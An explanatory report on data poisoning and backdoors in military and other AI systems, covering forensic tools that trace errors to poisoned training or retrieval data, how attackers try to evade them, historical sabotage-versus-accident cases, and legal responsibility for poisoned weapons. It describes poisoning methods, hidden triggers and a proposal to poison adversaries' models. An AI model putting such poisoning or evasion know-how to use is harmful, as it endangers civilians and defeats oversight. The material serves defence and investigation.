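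An inspector who can't recognise a recovered trigger will have trouble judging whether it was planted. In the competition, organisers showed recovered triggers to 100 people and asked them to identify each one from eight options. One TrojAI team's program produced a picture of a clownfish that 92% of them recognised and a smiley that 82% did. Only 5% recognised a wood-grain pattern and 3% an apple, both worse than guessing.

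Even a clear picture of a trigger may not show whether someone planted it. Another of the competition's triggers was an ordinary fork, which 85% of people recognised. It made the model answer "cicada", which an inspector would reasonably find suspicious because forks rarely appear in photographs of insects. But if an attacker had linked the fork to plates instead, the inspector would probably have assumed that the model learned the link from ordinary training pictures. Similarly, an enemy who wants to hide military trucks could use a real delivery company's stripe as the trigger.

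By testing their detector on enough pictures of striped trucks, the army's engineers could establish that it misses, say, 97 in 100. They could also learn whether it reacts to any yellow mark or only to a stripe of a certain width. These results would be enough to warn the units that use the detector and to start repairing it. To show that someone intended the weakness, the engineers would usually need evidence from outside the model, such as a record of who had handled the training photographs.

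## After a failure, can anyone tell accident from attack, and what happens meanwhile?

Suppose enemy trucks with yellow stripes on their roofs drive past an army's drones and overrun a base. Engineers soon confirm that the truck detector misses striped trucks, but inspecting the model can't show whether anyone planted the weakness. Investigators have to look at records, people and the enemy instead, and the government may have to respond long before they finish.

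### Evidence outside the model

| Evidence | What would suggest an accident | What would suggest an attack | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Staff entered the wrong labels during normal shifts | An account changed 300 labels while its owner was on leave | A spy on the staff also works normal shifts |
| Dated copies of data and weights | The labels were already wrong in the first delivery | The labels were right in March and wrong in April | A clerk may have loaded the wrong file in April |
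| Provenance records | The striped trucks all belong to one delivery company | The striped trucks all come from a supplier with links to the enemy | An honest supplier may have bought bad data from someone else |
| Intelligence about the enemy | Enemy officers were surprised to get past the drones | The enemy painted the stripes a week before the attack | The enemy may have discovered the weakness without planting it |

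Intelligence is the most direct evidence of intent, but it is the evidence an army is least likely to publish, so other governments may have to trust the army's account.

Engineers can also remove the suspect photographs, retrain the detector and see whether it still misses striped trucks. They can then retrain a second copy after removing the same number of photographs at random. If the error disappears only in the first copy, the suspect photographs caused it. This test can't show whether someone mislabelled them deliberately or by mistake, but investigators would know whose log entries to read.

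Much of this evidence disappears quickly or is held by someone else. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks it by how fast it decays. The numbers in a chip's memory may last less than a second, and the exact text that a language model received usually disappears with the request unless somebody logged it. Model weights and training data last for years, but they usually stay with the developer. Whoever is harmed first therefore often can't get the evidence that would best explain the harm.

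In one invented case, an AI assistant steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer can examine the training data and, with high confidence, trace the behaviour to poisoned examples. The firm has only its logs and documents, which support a partial explanation. An outside regulator can show that the assistant behaves badly but not why, and then learns that the developer has already updated the model. An army that rents a model from a company would be in the firm's position, and a foreign government whose citizens the army had killed would be in the regulator's.

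Dehghantanha and Homayoun want developers to provide a verifiable, dated record that links each output to the model version and data behind it. They also tell investigators to consider that a model may have caused harm while working normally, without any attack. Nobody has tested their procedure on a collection of real investigations.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its training data

Investigators often don't know which training photographs to suspect. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) built what they believed was the first tool for tracing a neural network's wrong answer back to poisoned training data. One poisoned picture has little effect by itself, so the tool looks for groups of pictures.

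The tool first estimates how forgetting each training picture would change the model's final layer. It then sorts the pictures into two groups by these changes. For each group, it adjusts a copy of the model to forget those pictures, then tests the copy on the input that the original model got wrong. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original was, the error didn't depend on the forgotten pictures, and the tool rules them out as a cause. It repeats the process on the remaining pictures until it can't rule out any more.

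The researchers tested the tool on nine combinations of attack and dataset. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned ones. In one test, 5,000 of 50,000 pictures were poisoned. Based on its scores, the tool found about 4,945 of them and wrongly flagged about 25 clean pictures. The slowest trace took about three and a half hours. An older method, which estimates the influence of each picture separately, scored below 69% on the same collection and had not finished a larger one after 15 days.

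Attackers who tried to evade the tool mostly weakened their own attacks. In one experiment, making the poisoned pictures look more like clean ones cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28%. About 96% of the pictures the tool identified as the cause were still poisoned.

These results depend on the investigator having generous access to the model, all its training data and the exact input that caused the failure. The standard backdoor tests also poisoned 10% of the data, whereas a spy who altered 300 of an army's 200,000 photographs would poison 0.15%.

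Shan and colleagues also tested whether the tool would mistake other errors for poisoning. They gave it 500 ordinary mistakes and 2,000 inputs altered to fool an unpoisoned model, and it correctly ruled out poisoning every time. With only 500 ordinary mistakes tested, the false alarm rate for them could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

However, the researchers picked the ordinary mistakes at random from the pictures that the models got wrong, and did not test training pictures that somebody had mislabelled by accident. The tool would probably flag those pictures too, as the inspection methods do, and an investigator who took its result as proof of poisoning would accuse a careless contractor of sabotage.

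Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might design a failure to make their tool blame an innocent data supplier. They say nobody should assign blame without reliable provenance records and a person to confirm the result.

### Tracing since 2022

Researchers have since extended tracing to other kinds of system. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, look for the participants who poisoned a jointly trained model. In federated learning, each participant keeps its own data and sends only proposed changes to the shared model. Several allied armies could train a detector this way without sharing their photographs. If a trace led to one ally's changes, investigators would still have to find out whether that ally had a spy, an intruder or a careless contractor.

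*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a paper on models that help programmers write code, says that such methods usually need a stored copy of every participant's changes. It adds that developers of those models don't keep this information and that there are no retrieved documents to examine either.

Tracing an error is easier when a chatbot has looked up documents before answering, because the documents still exist. *TracLLM* (2025) searches them for the texts that led a language model to a wrong answer, but someone must notice the wrong answer first. The method can also find the texts behind a correct answer, so it shows which texts influenced the model, not whether they were malicious. A text it finds could be an enemy's forgery or a colleague's honest mistake.

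*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports that a similar method, at its most sensitive setting, caught more than 90% of poisoned cases with nearly every language model tested. Users can also tune the method to keep false alarms below 10%, and a balanced setting still caught over 80% of poisoned cases. These rates are useful for choosing which documents to read first but much too low for accusing a foreign government.

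In 2026, Hershkovitz still described forensic attribution of poisoning as immature and costly. Cases involving older machines offer examples of how investigations go when a state may be responsible.

### Stuxnet: sabotage that looked like bad parts

In 2009 and early 2010, an unusual number of centrifuges failed at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The cause appears to have been Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. The security company Symantec found that the worm was designed to run the centrifuges' motors too fast for 15 minutes, leave them alone for about 27 days, and then slow them almost to a stop for 50 minutes. It also hid its changes from the operators.

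The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The journalist Kim Zetter reported that Iran normally replaced about 800 a year because of defects and breakages, so its engineers already had a reasonable explanation for the damage. According to David Sanger's 2012 account in The New York Times, the Americans intended Iran to blame bad parts or incompetence, and Iran did dismiss some staff.

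The decisive evidence came from outside the plant. In June 2010, a security company in Belarus found the worm while investigating a customer's computers in Iran that kept restarting. Other analysts took months to work out its purpose. That November, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

Counting broken centrifuges might never have revealed the Stuxnet sabotage, but experts could analyze the worm because it was a separate program. Data poisoning leaves no such program, so an investigator would have only the model and, if the army had kept them, the altered training photographs.

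### USS John S. McCain: an accident that looked like sabotage

On August 21, 2017, the American destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. It was the US Navy's fourth serious accident in the western Pacific that year, and the second fatal collision in about two months. Many people wondered whether somebody had hacked the ships. Admiral John Richardson, the Navy's top officer, said there was no sign of this but that the Navy's review would consider it. The Navy also sent cyber specialists to examine the McCain.

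In a report published that November, the Navy said a sailor had accidentally moved the steering to another console while trying to move only the speed control. The helmsman's wheel stopped working, so the crew believed the steering had failed. They slowed only one of the two propellers, which turned the ship towards the tanker. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the collision to poor Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge.

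A series of accidents can look like a coordinated attack. These accidents did have a common cause, which was insufficient training in the fleet rather than a hacker. The Navy had the ship, the consoles and the surviving crew, and it still took about ten weeks to publish its findings.

### The RQ-170: two governments, two stories

In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 stealth surveillance drone that looked almost undamaged. Iranian officials said their electronic warfare unit had brought it down. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed its communications and then sent it false GPS signals to make it land in Iran. American officials said its operators had lost control of it and that there was no indication of hostile action.

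No official public finding has settled the matter. An intact drone fits the Iranian account, but a drone that lost its link could also have come down fairly gently by itself. Spoofing was possible in principle, though military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate.

Iran had the aircraft and the United States had the flight records, so neither side had all the evidence. Each also had a reason to prefer its own story, because a hijacking made Iran look skilful and a malfunction implied that America's other drones were safe. A government's statement about the cause of such a failure is therefore weak evidence when it gives the explanation that suits that government best.

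### What one clue is worth

Investigators rarely get proof, so they need a way to combine weak clues with what they already believed. Suppose that 10% of failures like the one at the base are attacks. An investigator then finds that somebody edited the labels from the account of an employee who was on leave. Suppose investigators would find this after 50% of attacks but only 10% of accidents, perhaps because a colleague had borrowed the password. The clue is then five times as likely after an attack as after an accident.

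Out of 1,000 such failures, 100 would be attacks and 900 would be accidents. The clue would turn up in 50 of the attacks and 90 of the accidents, so the probability of an attack is 50/140, or about 36%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly if the investigator uses odds:

odds after the clue = odds before × (probability of the clue after an attack / probability of the clue after an accident)

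The odds of an attack start at 1 to 9 and rise to 5 to 9, which is again a probability of about 36%. An accident is still more likely, even though the clue seems to point strongly to an attack.

The table shows how the answer changes with the starting estimate and with more clues of the same strength, if the clues are independent.

| Starting probability of attack | After one clue | After two clues | After three clues |
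|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 20% | 56% |
| 10% | 36% | 74% | 93% |
| 50% | 83% | 96% | 99% |

Clues often depend on one another. If the army also finds that the label file changed that night, it learns little, because the edits from the borrowed account would have changed the file anyway. Missing logs may also be almost useless as evidence of an attack. An intruder might have deleted them, but the system might never have kept any. In 2025, the Army's prototype command network had no logs of users' activity.

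The initial estimate of how likely an attack is matters as much as the evidence found after the failure, and nobody has good data for that estimate. Sisson writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that there is no widely accepted way to estimate how likely any category of AI-powered military crisis is. Two careful officials could read the same log and put the chance of an attack at 5% and 83%, because one started at 1% and the other at 50%.

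If there is a 36% chance that the failure was an attack, the army should stop relying on the detector, change its passwords and copy its records. Bombing another country on the same evidence would be reckless, because there would be almost a two in three chance that nobody had attacked.

### Retaliating for an accident

Governments may not wait for investigators, particularly if they fear another attack. In a 2023 policy brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim describe several ways AI failures could turn a crisis into a war. An attack on an enemy's AI system could spread further than the attacker intended. A faulty system could give leaders bad information, leading them to act without realising how the other side would see it. Or a government could discover that somebody had compromised one of its systems and decide to strike while its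 weapons still worked.

An intruder who sabotaged nothing can still prompt a country to strike early. Suppose a country's air defence software fails during a tense week, and its technicians then find a foreign intruder in the network. The intruder may have spent a year only copying files, while a bad update caused the failure. But officials looking for a culprit would now have one, and they would have little time to learn that the two events were unrelated.

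A crisis also changes how people read the evidence. In a quiet year, an official might assume that 10% of such failures are attacks, and one clue might raise the estimate for a particular failure to 36%. With enemy troops at the border, the same official might start at 50%, and the same clue would raise the estimate to 83%. The higher starting estimate could be reasonable, because enemies attack more often in a crisis. But accidents also become more frequent, as tired people use their systems harder and in new conditions, and officials may forget to allow for that.

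The country that was hit has even less evidence of the cause. In Sisson's account of an AI-powered crisis, that country sees a military machine kill people or wreck equipment, whether the cause was a technical failure or a deliberate use of force. It can't inspect the machine's software, and any explanation it receives will come from the government that fired.

Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the same US-China dialogue, proposes adding technical checks to crisis communication channels so that governments can tell genuine failures from hostile acts. This would be valuable, but a convincing check would probably require one side to show the other its logs. The logs could reveal how its weapons work, and the other side might suspect they were forged. Colin Kahl, an American participant, warns that the openness needed to build confidence can create security weaknesses.

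Rivals could partly solve this by exchanging cryptographic fingerprints of their logs every day while keeping the logs secret. After an accident, a government could release the relevant log, and its rival could check that nobody had rewritten it since the fingerprint was shared. This wouldn't expose false entries that somebody had prepared before the accident.

AI may also make false evidence easier to produce. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that disinformation made with AI could obscure who carried out an attack, in a section headed with the claim that confident attribution "becomes impossible". The heading is stronger than the argument supports. Forged messages might fool the public for a week but not an intelligence service with its own agents or intercepts. Public anger during that week could still be enough to start a war.

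### Blaming a hacker

The United States said its RQ-170 drone had malfunctioned, which was less embarrassing than a hijacking. An army that has killed civilians has the opposite incentive, since it may prefer to say that an enemy altered its database rather than admit that nobody had updated it for seven years.

Outsiders would have trouble disproving this. The army controls the logs and can refuse, sometimes legitimately, to release them on grounds of national security. Even the public account of the Minab strike, in which officials blamed outdated data rather than hackers, rests largely on anonymous sources.

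A false claim of hacking also does practical harm. If the army blames a particular country, that country has to answer an accusation it knows is false, and may suspect that the army is looking for a pretext. The army may also spend a year improving its network security while the other outdated records stay in the database. Officials may sincerely believe the claim, because a hack is easy to imagine and investigators who search any large network hard enough will probably find some sign of intrusion.

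### Giving up on a sound system

An enemy may not need to poison a system if it can persuade the army that it has done so. If the enemy's defence minister announced on television that the army's truck detector contained a backdoor, engineers could search for one and find nothing, but that wouldn't prove the minister wrong. Hershkovitz notes that poisoning that stays inactive until a crisis leaves defenders unsure whether their models have been poisoned.

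With the error rates in the earlier example, an army that switched off the detector and went back to unaided analysts would make 80 extra mistakes per 1,000 vehicles. Switching it off might save a base if the enemy's announcement was true, but if it was a bluff, the enemy would have caused those extra mistakes just by making the announcement. An army could reduce the harm from a bluff by keeping a second detector trained on different data.

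Samotin (2026), who tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy for automation bias, describes excessive reliance on military decision-support systems and premature distrust of their outputs as the two main concerns about them. Samotin adds that evidence on how armed forces interact with AI is still limited. It is therefore hard to predict whether officers would ignore a warning about a poisoned system or abandon the system too quickly. The same officers might also trust a system for months and then refuse to use it after one alarming report.

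### The missile India fired by accident

The closest recent test of how a nuclear-armed state reacts to another's accident came on March 9, 2022, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos, a fast cruise missile, into Pakistan. As far as is publicly known, AI was not involved. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile for about seven minutes before it came down. It landed roughly 125 kilometres inside the country and damaged a wall in a residential area, but nobody was hurt, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022).

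India said nothing publicly for two days. Its Defence Ministry then called the incident "deeply regrettable" and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022). In August, a formal inquiry found instead that three officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed them. Both explanations describe an accident, but the shift in blame from a machine to people could make anyone in Pakistan who had doubted the first statement feel justified.

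Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. The sources are anonymous, so it isn't clear how far the preparations went. Kimball's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (2022) confirms that Pakistan did not fire.

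The two armies have a hotline for such emergencies, but India did not use it to warn Pakistan while Indian air force officials moved to shut down the missile systems, according to NDTV's summary of the Bloomberg report. South Asian Voices' *The Luck Factor Preventing Nuclear War in South Asia* also cites several media reports that the hotline went unused. A call within minutes would have taken India almost no effort and given Pakistan evidence of an accident before anyone had to decide whether to fire back.

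Pakistan asked whether India's armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile, according to Business Standard's *BrahMos can't be mistaken for nuclear-tipped missile*. Atia Ali Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani research institute, still questions whether the launch was accidental.

### Uncertainty as a way out

Not knowing the cause can also help keep the peace. At a press conference after the BrahMos landed, Pakistan's military spokesman said that the missile was certainly unarmed, that he was not attributing any intention to India, and that it was for India to explain. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India Pakistan Missile Agreement* describes this statement and India's later expressions of regret. Because the question of intent was left open, Pakistan could protest loudly without having to retaliate, and India could admit that it had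 made a mistake but not that it had committed an act of aggression.

A government that says it is certain it was attacked will come under pressure to respond. If it says the cause is unclear, it can demand an inquiry and wait for tensions to ease. Its rival also gets time to find out what happened, which it may not know at first. Officials might accept an explanation they privately doubt if the alternative is a war neither side wants. Perfect forensics could therefore sometimes be dangerous, because proof of a minor attack would remove the option of ignoring it.

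The argument is persuasive for minor incidents, but Pakistan had unusually good reasons to think the launch was an accident. A single unarmed missile had hit nothing of military value. If Pakistani officers had initially thought an attack and an accident equally likely, and an accident was 20 times as likely as an attack to look like this, the probability of an attack would have fallen from 50% to about 5%.

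A mistake by a targeting system would probably offer no such reassurance. If software labels a border police station as a missile battery and an officer approves the strike, the missile will be armed and will hit the building the officer chose. Everything about the strike will look deliberate to the country that owns the police station, and most of it will have been deliberate. The only sign of an accident would be the wrong label on a screen in the attacking country's command post.

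If governments routinely accept malfunction as an explanation, a state could also test its neighbour's defences and call it an accident. This probably wouldn't work often. If a second Indian missile had landed in Pakistan a month after the first, few people there would have believed that it was also launched by accident during routine maintenance.

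## Who is legally responsible when the error was planted by someone else?

When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, nobody doubted that India was responsible. Responsibility is less clear when one country's weapon hits a second country because a third has tampered with the weapon.

An American law professor has worked through a hypothetical case. State A builds a fleet of armed underwater drones that launch missiles by themselves when they detect an attack on A. State B secretly poisons their training data so that they will detect threats where there are none. B knows the drones may fire at something harmless, but doesn't necessarily want them to. The drones then mistake a 1,000-passenger cruise ship, registered in neighbouring State C, for a warship about to attack. They fire at the ship and at a naval operations centre on C's territory.

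### When is a state responsible?

In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules in draft articles that most lawyers treat as binding custom. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Pacholska (2022) explains in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that whatever a commander does in that role is attributable to the state, even if the commander exceeded their authority or ignored instructions. The conduct of people acting under the state's direction or control is also attributable to it, so B could not escape responsibility by hiring a criminal gang to poison the data.

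These rules currently apply only to human conduct, so the drones can't be responsible for anything. Lawyers would look at the conduct of the people who built them, tested them and sent them to sea.

The obligations come from two bodies of law. The UN Charter forbids a state to use force against another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. International humanitarian law governs how armed forces fight. They may attack only military targets (the principle of distinction), must not cause excessive civilian harm, and must take all feasible precautions. C's naval centre is a military target, so in a war A could lawfully have hit it. But C had not attacked anyone, so A still needs an excuse under the Charter. A needs an excuse under both bodies of law for hitting the cruise ship.

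### Honest and reasonable mistakes

On a strict reading of the UN Charter, State A is responsible however careful it was, even though its obvious excuse is that it made a mistake. The Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and none occurred.

Governments have not always read it so strictly. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner, Iran Air 655, for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not make it legally responsible, and several other governments, including Britain, France and Germany, seemed to agree. The law professor tentatively concludes that a state must act in good faith and as a reasonable state would, and that A should have to prove it did. But there is very little state practice on this point, and none of it involves AI.

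Lawyers also disagree about how humanitarian law treats an attacker's mistakes. Some say attacking civilians violates the principle of distinction whatever the attacker believed. Others say that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake would rule out. Pacholska finds modest support for the second view in a 2005 ruling by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a 2017 British court judgment, and the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States.

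Pacholska considers a hypothetical case in which an automated defence system guards a military base. Villagers fleeing an attack at night approach the base with machetes, and the system flags them as a threat. Pacholska thinks the commander can lawfully order fire if he or she asks human sentries to check, they confirm the threat, and nothing more could feasibly be done. It doesn't matter legally whether the false information came from an AI system or a sentry. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't matter whether an enemy planted it.

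In the other version, a fully autonomous system fires without human approval. Pacholska considers this a clear violation, because the commander deployed a system that left out a feasible check, and the state is responsible for that decision. A's drones look much more like this system. On Pacholska's view, A would have trouble defending the strike on the cruise ship even if its testing and security had been good, whereas the law professor would let A argue that it had been reasonable to trust the drones.

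### Poisoned before the weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires its parties to work out whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The treaty doesn't say how sure they must be. A weapon might recognise lawful targets 80% of the time in tests, and the reviewers would have to decide for themselves whether that was enough.

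If B poisoned the data before this review, A had a chance to find the problem. The professor thinks A is probably responsible, assuming a reasonable state would have had security to keep the poison out and would have run tests that revealed its effects.

The second assumption is doubtful. A would look careless for missing crude poisoning, but a well-made backdoor could pass any test a reasonable state would run. A's defence would therefore be stronger if B was more skilful, which C may find hard to accept. A's security would then matter more than its testing. A could hardly claim to have been careful if it had downloaded the training images from a public collection and nobody had looked at them.

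The professor would prefer a stricter standard, an "abundance of caution". Under that standard, A would have to hire friendly hackers to attack the drones, test the drones against a hostile system and demand very high confidence in the results. Few states appear to accept such a duty.

### Hacked after the review

Suppose instead that the data were clean, but B hacked the finished drones and altered their model. No earlier review could have caught this. Lawyers would ask how well A protected the drones in service, and whether the drones could shut themselves down after being tampered with.

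A might also plead force majeure, which legally excuses a state that can't meet its obligations because of an irresistible force or unforeseen event. The excuse fails if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a weapon's simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, while a state can be responsible for a poor weapons review if a design failure was overlooked. A hack doesn't clearly belong to either category.

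Some lawyers might accept the plea because A took reasonable precautions and B defeated them. Others would say that anyone who sends autonomous weapons to sea should foresee that an enemy will try to hack them. The second argument seems stronger, especially for drones that A meant to leave at sea indefinitely, where nobody could easily inspect them. A plea of coercion would fit poorly, because a coerced state normally knows what it is being made to do, whereas B's interference is closer to a hijacking that A didn't know about.

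| Cause of the strike on C | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, such as flawed training data | Responsible unless it can show that its testing and deployment were reasonable | Not involved |
| B poisons the data before the review | Probably responsible, if reasonable security and tests would have stopped it | Responsible to A for interference, and arguably to C for the strike |
| B hacks the drones after the review | May have met the standard or have an excuse, but lawyers disagree | The same |

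If the error was accidental, the passengers still die and A faces much the same questions about whether it took enough care. But A has nobody else to blame and C can claim against only one government, so A may be tempted to allege a hack.

Self-defence is lawful only if it is necessary. If C believes the allegation that B caused the strike, it should see no need to fire at A. To convince C, A would have to contact it immediately and perhaps show it evidence from inside the drones.

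Whether A owes C compensation even with a valid excuse is also disputed. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air 655 without admitting legal liability. Pacholska warns against reading much into such payments, because states also make them after obvious violations.

### What links State B to the missiles?

State responsibility doesn't generally depend on proving that conduct caused harm. This makes A's responsibility simple to assess, since its own weapons fired. B only altered data, which few lawyers would call a use of force in itself. Altering the data would more likely break the rule against intervening in another state's affairs, which gives A, but not C, a complaint against B.

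To hold B responsible for the missile strike, C has to show a causal link between the data and the strike. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) separates the factual test of whether the harm would have happened "but for" the conduct from the legal test of whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility.

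The factual test could be hard to satisfy if A's drones were already unreliable and might have fired at the cruise ship anyway. The legal test counts against B because B knew that the drones might launch missiles at harmless objects. If B had expected the drones only to miss real attackers, C's case would be much weaker.

B's responsibility wouldn't automatically cancel A's. C could reasonably claim both that A was careless with its weapons and that B made them attack a cruise ship.

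### Can it be lawful to poison an enemy's AI?

Sabotaging an enemy's weapons can be legal. In the Lieber Institute post that proposed poisoning adversaries' AI systems, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States could do so lawfully as covert action. American law requires the president to approve such action in a formal finding and to notify Congress. Conti thinks recruiting an engineer who works on the enemy's system would be the most effective method, but also the riskiest.

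Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict does not strictly apply to covert action in peacetime but recommends following its principles anyway. Under those principles, planners would poison only military models, such as one that recognises vehicles, and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. This would make the operation more careful than B's. But the argument rests mainly on American law, and a president's approval doesn't determine whether the operation violates another country's rights.

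Harm to civilians is the larger difficulty, as when a misfire hit C's cruise ship. Conti acknowledges that a poisoned system could misfire and cause destruction, and that an enemy might then blame the United States. Yet the post also lists misfires among the effects that could reduce an enemy's effectiveness.

The risk to bystanders depends heavily on the kind of error. Poison that makes an enemy detector overlook American trucks is less dangerous to them than poison that makes it report trucks where there are none. But it may be hard to cause the first error without also causing the second. Suppose the poisoned pictures train the detector to label American military trucks as buses. It may become worse at telling trucks from buses in general, and start labelling some buses as military. If it scans 5,000 buses a day and the share it mislabels this way rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, it will mark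 20 more buses a day as targets. In the handwritten-digit experiment, a planted trigger also affected digits that the researchers had never poisoned, so a trigger meant for one kind of object may affect others.

Many lawyers would treat the poisoning as an attack if the poisoner could expect it to injure people. In an armed conflict, the poisoner would then have to take precautions, including calling off the attack if the target turned out to be civilian. It's hard to see how anyone could do that with a backdoor planted three years earlier in a system they can no longer reach. Conti's case is therefore most convincing for poisoning that stops a weapon from firing, and weak for poisoning that might cause it to fire.

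### What should someone have checked at Minab?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States hasn't joined the treaty, but the rule also binds it under customary international law. The most prominent recent test of this precautions rule is the US strike on the school in Minab, where the known error was an outdated record.

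What is feasible depends on the time and information available. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that this target was easy to check. The building did not move, and the school had had an online presence for years. Unclassified satellite images showed that it had been fenced off from the neighbouring naval base, its watchtowers had been removed and a sports field had been painted on the asphalt. Under American doctrine, targeting officers should also review all sources of intelligence instead of accepting an inherited database code. A military lawyer reviews targets too, but would have found nothing wrong if shown only the old code.

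The article raises a second possible failure. Three missiles hit the compound, and investigators have to establish whether anyone looked at the result of the first strike before the others hit. If nobody did, or if somebody did and continued the attack, that could be a separate breach.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) similarly argues that the reported findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". US forces had previously used several intelligence sources and teams that advised on where civilians were, so Human Rights Watch wants to know whether those safeguards had broken down.

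In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo notes that targeting platforms let planners choose their datasets and can flag old data. She argues that if officers fed outdated records into such a platform, the failure to set it up properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* similarly argues that an army using AI to choose targets must verify that the AI is accurate and reliable.

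Suppose an intruder had changed the entry from "school" to "barracks" the night before. The duty to check would have been the same, and a recent satellite image would still have shown the sports field. The United States could have blamed the intruder for the false entry but not for the missing check. It would have had a real defence only if the intruder had also doctored the images and the officers had found nothing wrong after comparing them with another source.

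### From a violation to a war crime

A state can violate the law without anyone committing a crime. To prove a war crime, prosecutors must also show the accused person's state of mind, and lawyers disagree about whether prosecutors could do that for Minab.

According to a Just Security article, a mistake based on old data falls well short of "intentionally directing attacks" against civilian objects, a crime under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. That crime requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the chain appears to have known that the building was a working school. The article suggests charging dereliction of duty under American military law instead, which requires only negligence but covers only people in uniform.

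Bo is more willing to find a crime. A failure to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness. According to the Asser Institute interview, the failure at Minab was so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the officers had at least knowingly accepted the risk.

In September 2026 a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as finding "the requisite mental element of recklessness" and calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". The article also says that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school building. The mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at that building and had not strayed from the base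 next door, which does not imply that the United States knew the building was full of children.

The report is not binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission and Just Security disagree partly about which crime to consider. The mission accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of an indiscriminate attack, while Just Security applied the Rome Statute's stricter test for a deliberate attack.

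### Commanders, programmers and saboteurs

Bo (2025) wrote in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system. Bo is responding to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that autonomous weapons create no special problem. He reasons that a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no crime either, and he expects machines to make fewer such mistakes.

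Bo replies that human and machine errors are too entangled to compare in this way, and that armies are too quick to call the failure of a whole system a "mistake". In some aviation accidents, investigators blamed the pilot even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying. A court could likewise blame the commander who approved a strike and overlook the programmers or the people who reviewed the weapon. Bo expects future cases to depend less on whether someone wanted to kill civilians and more on whether they understood the risk and failed to act.

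That approach would suit a commander who had read a warning about poisoned data and used the detector anyway, but it would be unfair to one who had no warning and checked the target properly. Pacholska has a similar worry about commanders who deploy a thoroughly tested autonomous weapon that then malfunctions, and suggests that the law could treat such weapons as agents of the state. The state would then be responsible without anyone having to show that the commander did wrong.

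If someone planted the error, that person is also a suspect. Under the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime through somebody else who is not guilty of it. An intruder who listed a school as a barracks to have it bombed would have the intent that is hard to prove against the officers who ordered the strike. Prosecutors would first have to identify the intruder, and would probably need help from the government whose officers ordered the strike.

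## Which safeguards work against accidents, which against attacks, and which against both?

In the cruise ship case, State A's legal position depends largely on what it did to prevent the error. An army usually can't know whether its next error will come from a tired labeller or an enemy agent, and it can't take every precaution, so it helps to know which ones work against both accidents and attacks.

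| Mainly for | Safeguard | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Label audit | Consistent mistakes, such as farm trucks marked as military | Altered pictures with correct labels |
| Accidents | Expiry date on records | A barracks that has become a school | A false entry with a new date |
| Accidents | Test under new conditions | Failure in snow or with a new sensor | A backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test |
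| Attacks | Signed data and models | A swapped or damaged file | Wrong labels from an authorised labeller |
| Attacks | Access control | Intruders, and staff who go beyond their job | A spy who stays within it |
| Attacks | Simulated attack | Weaknesses the testers think of | Weaknesses they don't |
| Both | Provenance | Everything else from a source already known to be bad | Bad data from a source nobody suspects |
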